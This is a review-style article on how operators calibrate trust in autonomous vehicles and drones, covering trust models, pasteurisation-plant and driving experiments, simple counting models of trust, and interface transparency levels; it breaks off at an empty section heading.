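# How operators come to trust autonomous vehicles: behaviour, interfaces and handover

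## What calibrated trust means, and what an operator is trusting

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and how well the machine performs. It matters most for operators, the people who drive, supervise or remotely assist an autonomous vehicle and can intervene in what it does. An operator who trusts a vehicle too much may fail to catch its errors, while one who trusts it too little does work that the vehicle would have done well, and may do it worse. Researchers in human factors, the field concerned with how people work with technical systems, took up the problem in the 1980s. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) credits Muir, an early contributor, with several remedies: make a system's trustworthiness easier to perceive, let users adjust the standards by which they judge it, help them decide which functions to hand over, and correct trust that is already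 miscalibrated.

Suppose a supervisor watches four survey drones that report objects on the ground. Three are right in 95% of their reports, and the fourth is right in 60%. The supervisor has to accept or reject each report without seeing the ground.

The supervisor may trust or doubt each drone's behaviour, the screen, and the links between drones. A drone's behaviour is what it detects and how it flies. The screen is part of the human-machine interface, which comprises the displays, alerts and controls through which people and the system inform and direct each other. A screen can mislead even when every drone works perfectly, for instance by plotting an object where it was two minutes ago. The links between drones are the machine-machine interface, which they use to exchange data and divide up the search. If the fourth drone mistakes a boulder for a car and passes that label to its neighbour,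 both report a car, and the supervisor may take one error sent twice for independent confirmation. These links make the four drones a collaborative system, meaning several autonomous vehicles that share information and tasks and work under one human team.

Few studies use all three terms, so the split is only a way of sorting evidence. It is still useful because a supervisor who rejects a report of a car may doubt the drone, the map or the relay, and the rejection looks the same in each case.

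### Trust, trustworthiness and dependence

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, gave the definition that most work on automated vehicles has adopted. Trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a machine or another person. If the supervisor could see the ground as well as the drones can, there would be no uncertainty and no need for trust. The supervisor is also vulnerable, because a false report has consequences.

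Trustworthiness is a property of the machine. The fourth drone is right in 60% of its reports whatever anyone thinks of it. Dependence is the operator's behaviour in leaving the system to act or following its advice. (Lee and See call this reliance, a word that research on alarms uses more narrowly.) To keep attitude and action separate, Lee and See use a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Other factors also affect behaviour, including workload, perceived risk, the effort of switching the automation on, and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand. A hurried supervisor may accept the fourth drone's reports without trusting them, and a pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it. Lee and See therefore argue against defining trust as a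 willingness to act or a state of being at risk, since these definitions mix trust with everything else that affects behaviour.

What is the attitude based on? Lee and See name three grounds.

- **Performance** is what the automation does, now and in the past. For the fourth drone this is a record of 60%.
- **Process** is how it works. If the supervisor knows that the fourth drone's camera confuses shadows with objects when the sun is low, there is reason to trust it more at noon than its record alone would justify.
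- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for that. A drone meant for finding vehicles deserves less credit when it reports a person.

Muir had expected these grounds to develop from predictability first to faith last, as they tend to in friendships and marriages. A later experiment by Muir and Moray found the reverse. Operators who had read a description of what the automation was for started with faith in it, and judged its dependability and predictability afterwards. Lee and See conclude that the grounds are kinds of information, and that operators base their trust on whichever kind is available. On the first morning, the supervisor has a briefing but no record of how the vehicle performs. The comparison with trust between people is weakest for purpose, because a machine's purpose comes from its designers and it has no intentions towards its operator.

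### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Suppose the four drones report equally often. Out of 400 reports, 345 are right, or about 86%. A supervisor who expects every report to have an 86% chance of being right is correct about the fleet as a whole, but trusts three of the drones nine points too little and the fourth 26 points too much. (Expressing trust as a percentage is a simplification, but a harmless one here.) The supervisor lacks functional specificity, Lee and See's term for trust that attaches to particular parts or modes according to what each can do. Trust that treats all the parts alike is called system-wide trust, and experiments can measure how readily people fall into it.

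Trust can also be specific in time. The fourth drone's 60% might be an average of 90% in clear air and 30% in haze. An operator whose trust has high temporal specificity becomes warier as the haze comes in, while one whose trust has low temporal specificity still expects 60% whatever the weather.

Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. A supervisor who expects 80% from the good drones and 75% from the fourth ranks them correctly, but expects a gap of five points when the actual gap is 35. This supervisor would hardly react if a good drone began to fail.

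Trust can match trustworthiness by luck. A supervisor might distrust the fourth drone only because it is the oldest. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports a stricter test from the automation literature, under which trust is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The supervisor's distrust fails this test because it is based on the drone's age, so it would remain even if a repair made the drone more reliable.

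Overtrust is trust above what performance warrants. Lee and See connect it with misuse, in which people depend on automation where its assumptions do not hold. In their examples, the pilots of an Airbus A320 left the autopilot in control as it flew them into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted aground. They connect undertrust, which they call distrust, with disuse. Operators in some paper mills, for example, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Both connections are loose because many other things influence behaviour, and one person can make both errors at once, as the supervisor who expects 86% of everything does. More trust is therefore not always better. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a paper by researchers from several universities and BMW, criticises some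 studies for still trying to maximise trust regardless of what the technology can do.

People also differ in how much they trust a machine before they have seen it do anything. Hoff and Bashir, in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed 127 experiments from 101 papers published between January 2002 and June 2013, and sorted the variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which may vary with age, culture and personality. Situational trust changes from moment to moment with the weather, the manoeuvre or the operator's self-confidence. Learned trust comes from experience and from what the person has heard or read beforehand. *Trust in automated vehicles* finds the border between the last two unclear, because a driver learns about a car through particular situations. It favours a simpler division between what drivers expect before they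 use a system and how they adjust once they do. The layers matter for the four drones mainly because two supervisors who watch the same reports on the same screen may start with very different levels of trust.

### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

Each report from a drone is a piece of advice. It is right or wrong, and the supervisor accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes. The table below lists the names used for them in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), with invented figures for two supervisors who each receive 100 reports from the fourth drone.

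| Outcome | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right report accepted (correct adherence) | 57 | 47 |
| Right report rejected (detrimental overriding) | 3 | 13 |
| Wrong report accepted (detrimental adherence) | 30 | 20 |
| Wrong report rejected (corrective overriding) | 10 | 20 |

Both supervisors decide correctly 67 times in 100, but A accepts nearly everything, while B catches twice as many of the drone's errors and rejects more of its correct reports. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which applies the same ideas to lawyers who use AI, recommends instead measuring how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. These rates are 95% and 25% for A, and 78% and 50% for B.

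Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined an assessment of the car's photographs with one of its specifications. Some participants could see whether the two assessments agreed. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, but seeing agreement made participants accept more of the advice, both right and wrong. When advice is usually right, accepting more of it can raise a person's score without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

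In a variant of the scheme, the person decides first and sees the advice afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts four outcomes when the two differ and one of them is right: a person who was right either keeps their answer or switches to the wrong advice, and a person who was wrong either accepts the correction or refuses it. This version shows whether the advice changed the decision, so a supervisor who would have called the object a car anyway is not counted as depending on the drone.

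All of these schemes start from a piece of advice. But the supervisor also depends on a drone's silence, which implies that there is nothing below. Research on alarms distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the aid signals, from reliance, which is not acting while it is silent. The 95% and 60% in the example concern only compliance, because they leave out every object that a drone passed over without reporting.

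In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether compliance and reliance are independent. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures, and most of them had an alarm to help. Two versions of the alarm were right on 60% of trials, but one made only false alarms and the other only misses. Earlier theory had implied that false alarms would mainly reduce compliance and misses would mainly reduce reliance. Misses had roughly the expected effect. Participants found 95% of the failures that the alarm missed, presumably because they had gone back to watching the gauge themselves. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Participants whose alarm made false alarms told failures from normal readings less well than those with the miss-prone alarm (a sensitivity score of 2.04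 against 2.61), and even while the alarm was silent they tracked the target worse than people with a perfect alarm did. The groups were small, at about eight students each, but two alarms with the same overall accuracy led to different behaviour, so a single figure for trustworthiness leaves out the type of error, which operators also respond to.

### Who the operator is

The driver of a partly automated car sits at the controls and watches. In more capable cars, the driver does something else until a takeover request, an alert that asks a person to take control within a limited time. A safety driver is employed to watch and to serve as the human backup in a vehicle that a company is testing or does not yet run empty. A pilot flies an aircraft from the cockpit or from the ground. Drones at first increased the number of people needed, and Gledhill, Mercer and Goodrich describe a single unmanned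 aircraft that requires a vehicle operator, a payload expert and a mission manager.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote assistants do not monitor its robotaxis continuously. In February 2026 about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. They answer requests from the vehicle, which can use or reject the answer, so the four outcomes apply to the vehicle as well. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, notes that all seven said their vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance. It also cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo vehicle had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it wrong information. The title "assistant" does not always describe the work, since Tesla told the same office that its assistants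 can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that what counts is whether vehicle and assistant together are safe enough.

The supervisor of many vehicles is the person in the four-drone example. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, studied 131 people in a simulation of this job, and notes that it differs from the usual laboratory test of vigilance because the operator must keep switching between subtasks, with help from automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's proposed Part 108, a rule for drones that fly beyond the sight of anyone on the ground, would write this role into law as a flight coordinator, who monitors live flights, intervenes when needed and, according to the drone-software company AirData, can oversee several aircraft at once.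 The rule uses "operator" to mean the company responsible for the drones. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

In any of these jobs, the machine may leave more or less for the person to do. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a ten-step scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. At step five, the machine acts only if a person approves. At step six, the person has a limited time to veto the action, and at step seven, the machine acts and then informs the person. An operator who relies on the machine at step five has to approve its action, but at step six only has to do nothing, which can also happen because the operator is distracted.

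Researchers disagree about what an operator's trust in autonomous vehicles rests on, whether the operator is a driver who feels the car brake or a supervisor of forty vehicles who may have only a screen. Some think trust follows the system's behaviour, so operators who see enough of what a vehicle does well and badly come to trust it about as much as it deserves. Others think trust forms at the human-machine interface, because operators can judge only what the displays and alerts show them. A third group thinks trust depends on how the machines work together, because one vehicle's error can spread to others in a collaborative system, so the operator has to judge the group. Still others think trust is the wrong goal and would have designers work directly on what operators do and how safely person and machine perform together.

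## The view that trust follows the system's behaviour

On this view, operators trust a machine more after each success they see and less after each failure. Designers who want calibrated trust should therefore concentrate on making the machine behave well and consistently. Much of the early evidence comes from studies of operators running a simulated dairy.

### Faults in the dairy

Muir and Moray used a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant, and Moray ran further experiments on such a simulation with John Lee, the Lee of Lee and See. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes the plant, which Jieun Lee reprogrammed for a replication. Raw milk runs from a main vat to a heater. Milk that reaches between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised and flows to the output vat. Hotter milk burns and is wasted, and cooler milk returns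 to the main vat. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the main vat run dry, and can either type in a pump rate or leave the pump to an automatic controller.

Muir and Moray introduced errors into the pump and the display of its flow rate. The pump delivered either the exact rate requested or a rate that was off by a constant or unpredictably varying amount, and the display was either accurate or wrong in the same two ways. Constant errors reduced trust somewhat, and variable errors reduced it more. *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) reports that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Operators used the automation when they trusted it, did the job by hand when they didn't, and watched the automation less the more they trusted it.

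John Lee and Moray studied how trust changes over time in an experiment described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021). Participants ran a plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked. It dropped sharply on trial 26, when a pump failed to respond accurately, and dropped again on trial 40, when a second, persistent fault began.

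Trust recovered gradually after the brief fault. During the persistent fault it kept falling for a while, then partly recovered because operators had worked out how to compensate. This partial recovery fits the behaviour view well, since a person can learn to use a pump that always delivers 10% too much. Lee and See cite two other findings that fit this view. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one, and people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

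These experiments were small, and Muir and Moray's result for pump errors comes from six male engineering students. Jieun Lee repeated the plant experiment with twelve male students, nine of whom kept the plant running, and found that errors in the pump itself made no significant difference to overall trust. A randomly wrong display did reduce trust significantly, to an average rating of 75 out of 100, compared with 83 for an accurate display. A further experiment with engineering students showed the same pattern. Muir and Moray had also found that trust begins with faith, but in Jieun Lee's first replication dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. FORRT's atlas of replication studies, in its entry on *Trust in automation. Part II*, records the published version of this replication as a failure to reproduce the original.

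The new pump errors may have been too small to notice. At the default rate of 20 litres a second, the random error had a standard deviation of only 0.4 litres a second, and some participants never identified the errors. But the constant error lowered people's scores without significantly lowering their trust, which is hard to explain if trust follows the system's behaviour.

### Trust against self-confidence

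Operators in the dairy also had to judge how well they could run the pump themselves. They tended to choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own skill, and manual control when the reverse was true. Two operators who learn the same thing from a machine's behaviour can therefore use it differently. If both rate the controller at 7 out of 10, an operator who rates their own skill at 8 will probably take over, while one who rates their own skill below 7 probably won't.

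In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) reported four experiments in the dairy. Trust, self-confidence and each person's own bias together accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. The rule that operators use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence looks weaker in Jieun Lee's experiment with engineering students. The students ran the pump automatically 26% of the time when their self-confidence exceeded their trust, and 36% of the time when their trust was higher.

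Self-confidence can also be misplaced. Lee and See describe an experiment in which the automation's performance was based on the participants' own and matched it exactly, yet participants had more confidence in themselves. In a study of a navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The aid performed no worse in the familiar city, but the drivers there had a better alternative.

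Switching to manual control also stops people from seeing how well the automation performs. A person can watch an aid that marks possible targets without depending on it, but someone running a pump by hand can't see how the automatic controller would have done. Lee and See suggest this as one reason trust did not fully recover in the dairy once the automation improved. It may also explain why people differ so much, because those who start with slightly less trust don't engage the automation and so never see the performance that leads others to trust it more.

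### How much of trust comes from behaviour

Yang and colleagues tested the view with more people and many more failures. Seventy-five participants studied a set of pictures and then, in each of 40 trials, picked which of two pictures they had seen before. They made a first choice, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect. After the last trial, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 respectively. So after roughly ten minutes of use, groups with a more reliable aid trusted it more, although the groups differed only in the aid's behaviour. Participants' general tendency to trust machines also predicted their final ratings.

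Schaefer and colleagues pooled a wider literature in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016). Thirty studies provided comparisons of trust between conditions, and sixteen provided correlations between trust and another factor.

| Type of factor | Average difference in trust, in standard deviations | Average correlation with trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
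| All factors | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| The automation | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| The person | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| The environment | Too few studies | Too few studies |

The correlations favour the behaviour view. When squared, they show that factors to do with the automation are associated with about 17% of the variation in trust, and factors to do with the person with under 3%. However, the comparisons between conditions show little difference between the two types of factor, and the automation factors include a machine's characteristics as well as its performance. This meta-analysis extended an earlier one on trust in robots by Hancock and colleagues (2011), which Jieun Lee cites as evidence that a system's performance has a large effect on trust.

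### Why some errors cost more than others

If trust follows the system's behaviour, it can respond only to behaviour the operator notices, which may partly explain why false alarms and misses have different effects. A false alarm interrupts the operator, who checks and finds nothing wrong, whereas a miss may go unnoticed. In the gauge-watching experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms had broader harmful effects than misses. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) reports an experiment on how an imperfect decision aid's bias towards one type of error affects trust and dependence in a simulated drone collision-avoidance task. The choice of bias matters in practice for drones because a false alarm causes a needless manoeuvre, while a miss may lead to the loss of the aircraft.

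What people hear about a machine can offset the effect of what they see it do. People respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but Lee and See cite an experiment in which gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this slowdown.

Errors also seem to lower trust more when the operator would have got the answer right alone. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, wrong advice lowered trust by an average of 5.0 points when it led people away from a correct first choice and by 4.2 points when their first choice was also wrong, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When people ignored the wrong advice and kept their correct answer, trust fell by only 3.7 points. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points if it rescued people from a mistake and by 1.2 if it agreed with them. An expert and a novice could therefore trust the same aid differently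 after seeing it make the same errors, because the expert would find more of the failed tasks easy.

Early failures do lasting damage to trust. Lee and See report that when automation is unreliable at first and then improves, people trust it less than its later performance warrants, while trust holds up better when reliability starts high and declines. Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, found a related pattern in driving. Participants watched a recorded simulator drive through ten intersections and pressed a key if they wanted to take over. At some intersections, the car braked late and hard instead of slowing smoothly. Trust grew at first, fell sharply at the first hard stop, and then recovered more slowly than it had first grown. A second hard stop did less damage, perhaps because people had already learned from the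 first that the car was imperfect. In simulator studies by Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, trust also recovered after takeover requests.

The size of a system's errors can affect whether people come to trust it. In *Examining driving behaviors and trust in an in-vehicle warning system under uncertainty*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) had 36 people drive through a simulated roundabout with a system that warned of imminent crashes. One group received warnings with small timing errors and the other received warnings with large ones. Trust rose over time in the first group, even though the warnings were never exact, so people evidently tolerate some imprecision. Trust fell in the second group, where larger errors were also associated with less safe driving.

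Lee and See found some evidence that trust falls quickly when a machine's reliability drops below a certain level, but estimates of that level vary with the system and the setting, at 90%, 70% and 60%. Kaufman (2025), in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, found that the effect on trust of an error in a car's communication with its rider also depended on the driving situation.

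### Cars and pods

Most of these results come from screens and simulators, but *Trust in automated vehicles* describes a study that Beggiato and colleagues ran on real roads. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front, read about it in the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, with no substantial drop. This is roughly what the behaviour view predicts for a system that mostly works, because each drive teaches the driver less than the one before. The study had no comparison group with a worse system, so some of the rise may have come from familiarity.

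A car's behaviour also includes how it drives. *Driving Style* (2019), a study by researchers at the University of Warwick and Jaguar Land Rover, put 43 people in real driverless pods in a warehouse laid out like a town centre. About half rode in pods that slowed down and crept out at junctions, as a human driver might when a wall blocks the view. The rest rode in pods that either drove straight through or stopped for another pod that was still out of sight, as if its position were already known. Trust rose over four rides in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference (observed statistical power was about 25%), and the riders were closer to passengers than to operators, since their only control was an emergency stop.

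*Designing for Appropriate Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Ekman, 2020) found that driving style affects trust. The study covered seven everyday traffic situations and used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person stands in for the automation. Driving style mattered mainly because it helped people predict what the car would do next. They also responded to how considerate the driving seemed, and to how difficult and risky they found each situation. On this account, a car that brakes early for a pedestrian earns trust partly because the braking shows that it has detected someone. The car's movements inform the person inside much as a display would, which makes behaviour and interface harder to separate.

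### Counting successes and failures

The behaviour view is easy to turn into arithmetic. Let trust be the share of successes in everything that the operator has seen:

trust = successes / (successes + failures)

If a drone has been right eight times and wrong twice, trust in it is 8/10, or 0.80. Ten more correct reports raise trust to 18/20, or 0.90. If the next report is wrong, trust falls to 18/21, about 0.86, and nine correct reports in a row restore it to 0.90.

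Now suppose that the operator gives one failure as much weight as five successes. The same wrong report adds five to the failures, so trust falls to 18/25, or 0.72. The drone then needs 45 correct reports in a row to return to 0.90, since (18 + 45)/(25 + 45) = 63/70.

Trust is slow to build and quick to lose partly because a fair count of a reliable machine's record changes more after a failure than after a success, though researchers often treat the pattern as a bias. With equal weights and a record of 18 out of 20, another success raises trust by half a percentage point, while a failure lowers it by more than four. The level trust eventually reaches is a better sign of whether people give failures extra weight. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, equal weights should have brought participants' trust close to 70, 80 and 90, but it finished at 57, 74 and 82. If those ratings are treated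 as percentages, which is a generous assumption, each failure counted for roughly one and a half to two times as much as a success, so a weight of five is high.

Yang and colleagues also describe a more developed model, in which trust at any moment follows a Beta distribution, a curve over the values between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the running totals of successes and failures set the curve's shape, so the model represents how settled trust is as well as how high. For example, 8 successes out of 10 and 80 out of 100 both give 0.80, but one more failure with ordinary weight lowers the first to 0.73 and the second only to 0.79. This matches the finding that an average person's trust stabilises with repeated use of the same automation.

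Simple counting ignores order. A drone that fails twice and then works eight times ends on 0.80, and so does one that works eight times and then fails twice. The model that Lee and Moray fitted to the dairy gives more weight to recent events. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, write it as:

Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t−1) + A₁ Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ Performance(t−1) + A₂ Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ Fault(t−1) + a(t)

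Trust on trial t depends on trust on the previous trial, the plant's performance and faults on both trials, and a random term, a(t). φ₁ sets how much trust carries over from one trial to the next. If φ₁ were 0.7 and a one-trial fault lowered trust by three points, 2.1 points of the loss would remain on the next trial, then about 1.5, then about 1 (ignoring the separate term for the previous trial's fault). Because of this carryover, trust in the dairy took several trials to recover.

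The operator's choice between manual and automatic control can explain why a bad start does lasting damage. Fading memory can't explain it, because old failures should matter less over time. If the operator whose trust has just dropped to 0.72 has a confidence of 0.80 in doing the job by hand, they will switch the automation off. If they then can't see how it would have performed, they will never observe the 45 successes that would restore their trust, and it will stay at 0.72 however good the machine becomes.

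Published models predict fairly well, but their scores measure different things. John Lee's figures concern the use of automation and include each person's bias. Zhang and colleagues used XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict trust itself from demographic data and the vehicle's movement, with 86.42% accuracy. Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a grid alongside software agents that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the objects they found. Adding the effects of time moderately improved predictions of trust on the next trial. The model worked better for the group whose agents changed in ability from trial to trial than for the group whose agents kept the same ability for 21 trials in a row.

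Liu and colleagues improved their predictions by fitting separate models to "confident" and "skeptical" participants. The confident group started with more trust, lost it more slowly when the car drove badly, and had more during the recovery. A counting model could reproduce this by giving each group a different starting total and weight for failure, but those numbers would describe the people rather than the car.

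### Success and overtrust

An operator sees only a sample of what a machine does, and a good sample can mislead. Suppose an automated car mishandles one drive in 500. If a hundred drivers each take ten drives, about 98 of them will see nothing go wrong. If trust is measured as the share of drives that went well, each of those 98 drivers will have a trust of 1.00, and more drives of the same sort probably won't change it.

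The drivers in the cruise-control study had read about the system's limits in the manual, but the limits they never met on the road dropped out of their mental model of what the system could do. *Trust in automated vehicles* therefore argues that researchers should measure experience by the number of distinct situations a driver has met, rather than by time or distance. By this measure, a driver whose car has held its lane through 200 wide motorway bends is still inexperienced. The counting model would need a separate tally for each kind of situation, and many of those tallies are empty.

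People also watch a system less closely when it has worked well. According to Lee and See, people who had several tasks and a highly reliable automated system often failed to notice when the system went wrong, whereas people whose only task was to monitor the automation caught almost every failure. Researchers found the same thing when they repeated the multitask experiment with experienced pilots and with rarer faults. Missed failures make a system seem more reliable than it is. If a machine is right 80% of the time and its operator mistakes half of the failures for successes, it will appear to be right 90% of the time, which gives the operator reason to watch it even less.

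Moray partly defended such operators. Watching a machine takes attention from other work, so someone with other work to do should not constantly watch one that rarely fails, and may miss a few failures even when dividing attention sensibly. Experience can also improve monitoring. In a multitask flight simulation, returning a monitoring task to people for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of later failures. *Trust in automated vehicles* likewise treats malfunctions, and recovering from them, as a fundamental part of the experience that drivers need. Trainers can stage the faults they know about, but a driver who has never used the system in fog will have to learn its limits there from the manual or from a display of its current reliability.

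## The view that trust is formed at the human-machine interface

A supervisor in an office has a map with icons, some alerts and a few buttons, but can't feel a drone lurch in the wind or look at the ground beneath it. On this view, an operator's trust in a remote vehicle can rest only on what the interface conveys, so the interface's designers largely decide how well that trust can match the vehicle's performance.

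*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) describes an interface for a multi-drone system called Drone Response. Its maps show each drone's location and status, and a separate view shows each drone's current task.

The interface also determines whether the operator can tell a success from a failure, which the counting model of trust assumes they can do. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, had people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone and never told them the right answers, because those would rarely be available during a real inspection either. Such an operator has no successes or failures to count until someone checks the road, and the result will probably arrive on a screen too. The argument is weaker for a driver, who feels the car brake and sees the pedestrian it is braking for.

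### Trusting the screen and trusting the vehicle

A supervisor can think highly of the drones and still doubt the interface, such as whether the map is current or the stop button will work. But trust in the interface also affects trust in the vehicles, because the supervisor judges them by what the interface shows.

Suppose the map for the four survey drones freezes at noon without warning. The first drone is flying at 10 metres a second, so by 12:02 it may be 1.2 kilometres from its icon. It correctly reports a car beside a barn, but the map shows the drone over a lake, so the supervisor rejects the report and counts it as an error. If the drone is right in 95% of its reports and the supervisor rejects one in ten of those correct reports for this reason, the drone will appear to be right 85.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.90).

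At 12:01 the fourth drone's camera fails, but its icon still shows a working camera and a steady course. The supervisor receives no reports, just as if the field were empty, and marks it as searched. Because the map is frozen, the supervisor trusts a working drone less and still trusts a faulty one, and neither drone can correct the mistake by behaving differently.

An interface can show operators that contact with a vehicle has been lost. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes a display that uses a red X to mark where and when contact was last made. A dashed line shows where the vehicle was heading, another shows the route it follows when contact fails, and a solid circle shows where it will go once contact returns. With this display, a supervisor can attribute the silence to the radio link without judging the drone less reliable.

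### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is the extent to which an interface shows what a system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, based their model of transparency on situation awareness, an operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. The model has three levels, illustrated below with invented messages for the fourth drone on a hazy day.

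| Level | What the interface shows | Example message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | "Drone 4 is searching field C. Next: field D." |
| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints behind it | "Field D is next because the battery is too low to reach field E." |
| 3 | Projected outcomes, chance of success and uncertainty | "Field D should take 20 to 30 minutes. In this haze, about 3 in 10 reports will be right." |

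The level 1 message is enough for the supervisor to catch a drone searching the wrong field. With level 2, the supervisor can also catch a plan that looks sensible but rests on a bad assumption, such as an out-of-date battery reading. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) recommends that a drone explain what it knew at the time, what it decided and why. A supervisor who disagrees can then watch the drone more closely or reduce its autonomy. Level 3 helps with temporal specificity, since the supervisor learns about the 30% before accepting a string of false reports.

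An interface can show only some of the levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. They also describe designs that present the levels graphically rather than as text. A planned route appears as a dashed line and turns solid when the operator confirms it. Vehicles that can arrive sooner have larger icons, and an icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. An operator can then see at a glance why the software did not choose the nearest vehicle.

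More transparency should not always mean more trust. Chen and colleagues expect trust to fall when an interface reveals that a system is unreliable.

### Planning for several vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on people directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A but also offered Plan B. In three of every eight missions, outside information such as the commander's intentions made Plan A the wrong choice. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency.

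*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes what operators saw at three levels of agent transparency. The lowest level gave only the plan, such as a search of one sector by boat. The middle level added the agent's reasons, including the speed and coverage of the vehicles. The highest level added uncertainty, such as a note that the effect of fog on speed was unknown. The first two columns of figures below come from Bhaskara's account, and the other two are derived from those figures and from the agent's plans being right five times out of eight.

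| Interface | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Correct decisions overall | Plans accepted overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 64% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 63% |

When given reasons and notes on uncertainty, people accepted about as many plans as before but chose better among them. The reasons helped people judge both right and wrong plans, while the notes on uncertainty helped almost entirely with the wrong ones. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, by contrast, a more informative display led people to accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong.

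The questionnaire measured trust in the agent's analysis and display of information separately from trust in its recommendations. Trust in the analysis stayed about the same at all three levels of transparency, as Mercado and colleagues had expected, because the information on the screen was always accurate. Trust in the recommendations was higher at the highest level than at the lowest. So people can rate a display and its recommendations separately, at least when a questionnaire asks them to. Neither workload nor response time increased with transparency.

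Participants could compare the agent's reasons with their commander's messages, which probably explains part of the benefit. A supervisor who knows only what the screen shows is less likely to spot a bad reason.

Other experiments gave less consistent results. In one by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara reviews, participants guided a convoy with an agent's help. When the agent explained a change of route, for example by reporting dense fog in the area, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations. When the message also gave the age of the fog report, the benefit disappeared, perhaps because people didn't know how to interpret an hour-old report. In another, by Selkowitz and colleagues, showing predicted outcomes improved situation awareness and trust, but the improvement was no longer clear when the display also showed uncertainty.

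In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) found across 17 experiments that transparency had a promising effect on performance when people supervised agents or responded to their proposals. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies statistically and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Such an average is hard to interpret because "transparency" can mean anything from a battery gauge to a paragraph of reasons. Neither result shows whether a better display calibrates trust more than better machine behaviour does, but a few experiments have tested this directly.

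### Displays of uncertainty

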